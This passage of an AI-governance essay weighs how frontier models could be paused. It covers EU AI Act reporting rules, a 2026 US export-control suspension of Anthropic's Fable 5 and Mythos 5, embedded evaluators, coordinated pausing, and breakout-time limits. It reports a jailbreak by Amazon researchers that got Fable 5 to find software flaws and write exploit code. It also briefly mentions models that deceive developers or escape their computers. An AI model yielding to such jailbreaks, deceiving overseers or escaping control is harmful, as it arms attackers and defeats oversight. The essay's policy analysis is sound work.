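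The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will be reached. The notice may come well before release, but it covers only the amount of computation used in training, and a developer could send it months before the model gains a dangerous skill.

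The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. Signatories agree to run lighter tests during development at "trigger points", which they can define by elapsed time, training computation, stage of development or who has access to the model. Because each company chooses its own trigger points, the gap between tests could still be long.

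Signatories also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far. They promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The promise covers more than release, but it depends on the company's own judgement. The company sends its full assessment to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, around the time it releases the model.

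The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. A developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights. It has 10 days to report a death, and 15 days to report serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July 2026. If the breach was reportable in all four jurisdictions and the newer state laws had been in force, New York and Illinois would have required a report by 23 July, the EU by 25 July and California by 4 August. California's deadline would have fallen six days after OpenAI found and shut down the last checkpoint. It isn't clear that the breach would have counted there, because nobody died or was injured, so California would probably have had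 to rely on the clause about models that deceive their developers.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a systemic risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion of revenue, the maximum would be $600 million. That equals the cost of 60 days of pausing in the illustration, so a company that weighed only its own losses would have to take such a fine seriously.

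The Commission's powers are much weaker before a model reaches the market, because the Act largely exempts research, testing and development up to that point. The Commission could keep a dangerous model out of Europe, but the developer could continue training it in California. The Act also sets no deadline for the Commission to act on a warning.

### The government order against Claude Fable 5

The US government has no general law for stopping a dangerous model, but it stopped two models in June 2026. Anthropic had released both, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of cybersecurity partners.

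Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

| Date and time (US Eastern) | What happened | Time since the order |
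|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases the models | 3 days before |
| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials reportedly give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw them | 4 hours 21 minutes before |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | The export control order arrives | 0 |
| 12 June, 9:59 pm | One user's access ends | 4 hours 38 minutes |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for some US organisations | 14 days |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls | 18 days |
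| 1 July | Access to Fable 5 returns | 19 days |

Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026) relays Axios's account of the 1 pm call, which comes from an unnamed source. Anthropic published the time it received the order. The 9:59 pm time comes from Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, and shows when one user lost access, not when Anthropic confirmed that the last copy was offline. Even so, the government got a widely used model withdrawn about nine hours after its first call and less than five hours after its written order.

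The order was based on a jailbreak by Amazon researchers, whose prompts got around Fable 5's safeguards and led it to identify software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release voluntarily, and turned to export controls when that failed. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) that the company had no earlier notice of a national security threat. Both accounts could be true if the government made its unsuccessful request in the 1 pm call.

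Anthropic disputed the government's reasons the same evening. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it objected that the letter gave no specific details of the threat and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It warned that applying this standard to everyone would essentially halt all new frontier releases.

Anthropic's later tests supported its case. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but it also reports that government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The evidence suggests that the government stopped a model over a weakness that gave attackers little they couldn't get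 elsewhere.

The government's concern was still understandable. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. If someone had found a way to unlock all of those abilities in Fable 5, waiting two weeks for better evidence could have been very harmful. If the government made a mistake, it was less in acting quickly than in having no process for checking the evidence afterwards.

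### Was the suspension a binding pause?

Anthropic couldn't decline the order without risking penalties, so the suspension was far more binding than any of the companies' own pauses. But it began without clear conditions for ending it. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. When the controls ended, the stated reasons were instead Anthropic's commitments to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change.

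Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but refuses harmless coding requests more often. If the order had required such a fix from the start, the company would have known what to work on and outsiders could have judged when it was done.

The order didn't stop Anthropic from training models either. It restricted who could have access, so American staff could have continued a training run, even if losing their foreign colleagues made this difficult. Export controls are much better suited to threats from abroad than to a model that might escape from its developer's computers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, regards the order as the first known US use of export control powers in this way.

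The government soon asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of trusted partners at first, and the company complied. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that such oversight "should not become the long-term default". OpenAI did not say the request was legally binding, but refusing it would have been risky two weeks after the order against Anthropic.

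The formal US process is voluntary. Under an executive order of 2 June, companies can give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing those models to trusted partners. That is enough time for the hypothetical developer's 14-day expert test and four-day decision, but the company must choose to submit the model and agree to wait for the answer.

Anthropic still supports a legal power to block unsafe releases, as long as the process is transparent and fair. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reports that Amodei would base such decisions on mandatory tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

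A sensible law could keep the speed of the June order without its vagueness. For example, a regulator could order an immediate 72-hour stop, but to extend it, the regulator would have to give the developer its evidence and state what would end the stop. On the illustrative figures, a mistaken 72-hour stop would cost $30 million, compared with $180 million for one lasting 18 days. The regulator would also need the power to halt training and internal use. Otherwise, a developer could comply fully while its staff continued to improve and use the dangerous model.

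### Inviting outsiders in

Companies can also give outsiders some of these powers voluntarily. On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting independent evaluators inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The news agency ANI reported both pledges in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

Embedded evaluators could learn about a worrying result much sooner than a state government would. In the invented example, they could see it on day 14, while the state would get a summary up to three months later. They could also notice if staff kept requesting more tests to delay a decision. But they have no authority to order a pause, and a company that dislikes their conclusions could end the arrangement.

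A company could strengthen the arrangement with a contract that lets evaluators tell a regulator about a possible crossing within 72 hours without asking permission, and that bars the company from restarting paused work until the evaluators have checked its safeguards. The reporting term would be especially useful in the United States, where no state law requires prompt notice of a crossing that has caused no harm.

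A review of OpenAI's internal systems shows the value and limits of outside scrutiny without such powers. METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that they had found several new vulnerabilities during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI might not have found these itself. The company told the reviewers it had since fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they had not verified the fixes, so the public still has to take OpenAI's word for them. Because that assurance was limited to production safeguards, it didn't necessarily cover every weakness the reviewers found.

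Reviewers could address this by repeating their original tests on the repaired system, which should take much less time than finding the weaknesses did. OpenAI would have to give them continued access and wait for the results before relying on the fixes in a new training run.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is broader but weaker. Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for each company, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It could still help if the auditors publish critical reports.

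### Could developers all pause together?

*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper published by GovAI, proposes a scheme in which a dangerous result at one company leads its rivals to stop as well. It has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
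4. Researchers analyse the capability, and the developers put adequate safety precautions in place.
5. Developers resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

The scheme would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of pausing. In the earlier example, a company is 60 days ahead of its nearest rival and needs 90 days to build safeguards. It would end up 30 days behind if it paused alone, but would keep its 60-day lead if both companies paused. The leader would also have less reason to argue that its test results were inconclusive, since admitting that it had crossed a threshold would no longer give the rival an advantage.

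The paper considers four versions. In the mildest, each company decides for itself whether to pause, and only public pressure encourages it to do so. In another, developers agree in advance to pause together under certain conditions. In a third, they all use the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models fails. In the strictest, the law requires every developer to run the tests and pause if they reveal a dangerous capability.

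Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to pauses that rely on an agreement between companies. Competition authorities normally object when rivals agree to hold back products, because customers may face less choice and higher prices. An agreement to pause could look very similar, and the companies might even use it to protect their profits. A common auditor would reduce the need for rivals to talk directly, but they would still have agreed to stop together. A legal requirement avoids most of this problem, since each company would be obeying the law instead of making a deal with competitors. Governments could also grant a narrow exemption that covers safety pauses but not prices or ordinary release dates.

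One company's false alarm could also stop everyone. If five developers each had an independent 10 per cent chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one would be 41 per cent. The proposal partly deals with this by pausing only related work, so a worrying result in biology wouldn't have to interrupt a run devoted to mathematics. But modern models learn many skills at once, and companies would surely disagree about which projects were related.

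Telling rivals about a dangerous capability could also help them reproduce it. A notice could name the type of capability and the work that has to stop without explaining how the model gained the capability. Only the auditor or regulator would need those details.

Verification is harder. If five developers were each 95 per cent likely to comply, independently of one another, the chance that all five would stop would be 77 per cent. A company that suspected a rival of cheating might restart its own work, even if the suspicion was wrong. Embedded evaluators could help, and their findings would be much more persuasive if the same organisation inspected all the companies. That organisation would also need a way to detect runs on undisclosed machines.

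A national law also wouldn't bind foreign developers. Critics of the Fable 5 suspension argued that it gave Chinese companies time to catch up, and the same objection applies to a longer American pause. The objection is strongest when foreign rivals are close behind. If they are more than a year behind, a 90-day pause would leave most of the lead intact.

### Setting a limit by "breakout time"

Nuclear arms control has a related idea called breakout time, which is how long a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was designed to keep that time to at least a year, so that others would have time to respond if Iran broke the agreement.

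To apply the rule to AI, regulators would estimate how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from the best permitted model to a gravely dangerous one. They would then set the limit on permitted models low enough to keep that time above a chosen minimum. A target of two to three years would allow for large errors in the estimate and, with luck, still leave at least one year to detect and stop a violation.

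This is a warning level with a much wider margin, because it also has to cover the time governments need to discover a secret project, agree on what it means and intervene.

At the current pace of progress, the margin would be very large. If a capability doubles every 122 days, a one-year breakout time would limit models to about 13 per cent of the dangerous level, and a two-year breakout time would limit them to about 1.6 per cent. Some existing models might already exceed such a limit, so their developers would have to withdraw them or even delete their weights.

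Governments could set a looser limit if they restricted access to the specialised chips used to train AI models. If this lengthened the doubling time to a year, a two-year breakout time would permit models with 25 per cent of the dangerous ability. The limit would also have to be adjustable, because the breakout time would shrink if somebody leaked a much more efficient training method. Regulators would then have to lower the permitted level or reduce the number of chips anyone could hold.

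Chips are a promising place to start because their supply chain has a few bottlenecks. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. Governments could therefore track new production fairly well, but locating the many chips already in use would be much harder. Developers have also published the weights of some capable models, and no regulator can recall every copy.

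Estimating the breakout time is harder for AI than for nuclear weapons because a capable model can help researchers build a stronger one, while enriched uranium doesn't help engineers design better centrifuges. Progress could therefore speed up just before a dangerous capability, and a breakout estimated to take three years might take one. That uncertainty is a reason to choose a generous target, but it also makes the limit harder to justify to companies that would have to give up working products.

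Inspectors would have to check that nobody was secretly training a model above the limit, including in countries that distrust each other. They could start with the largest data centres, which are hard to hide and would give a rogue developer the fastest route to a dangerous model. Better algorithms would gradually make the agreement harder to verify, because developers could train a dangerous model with fewer chips and would no longer need the largest data centres.
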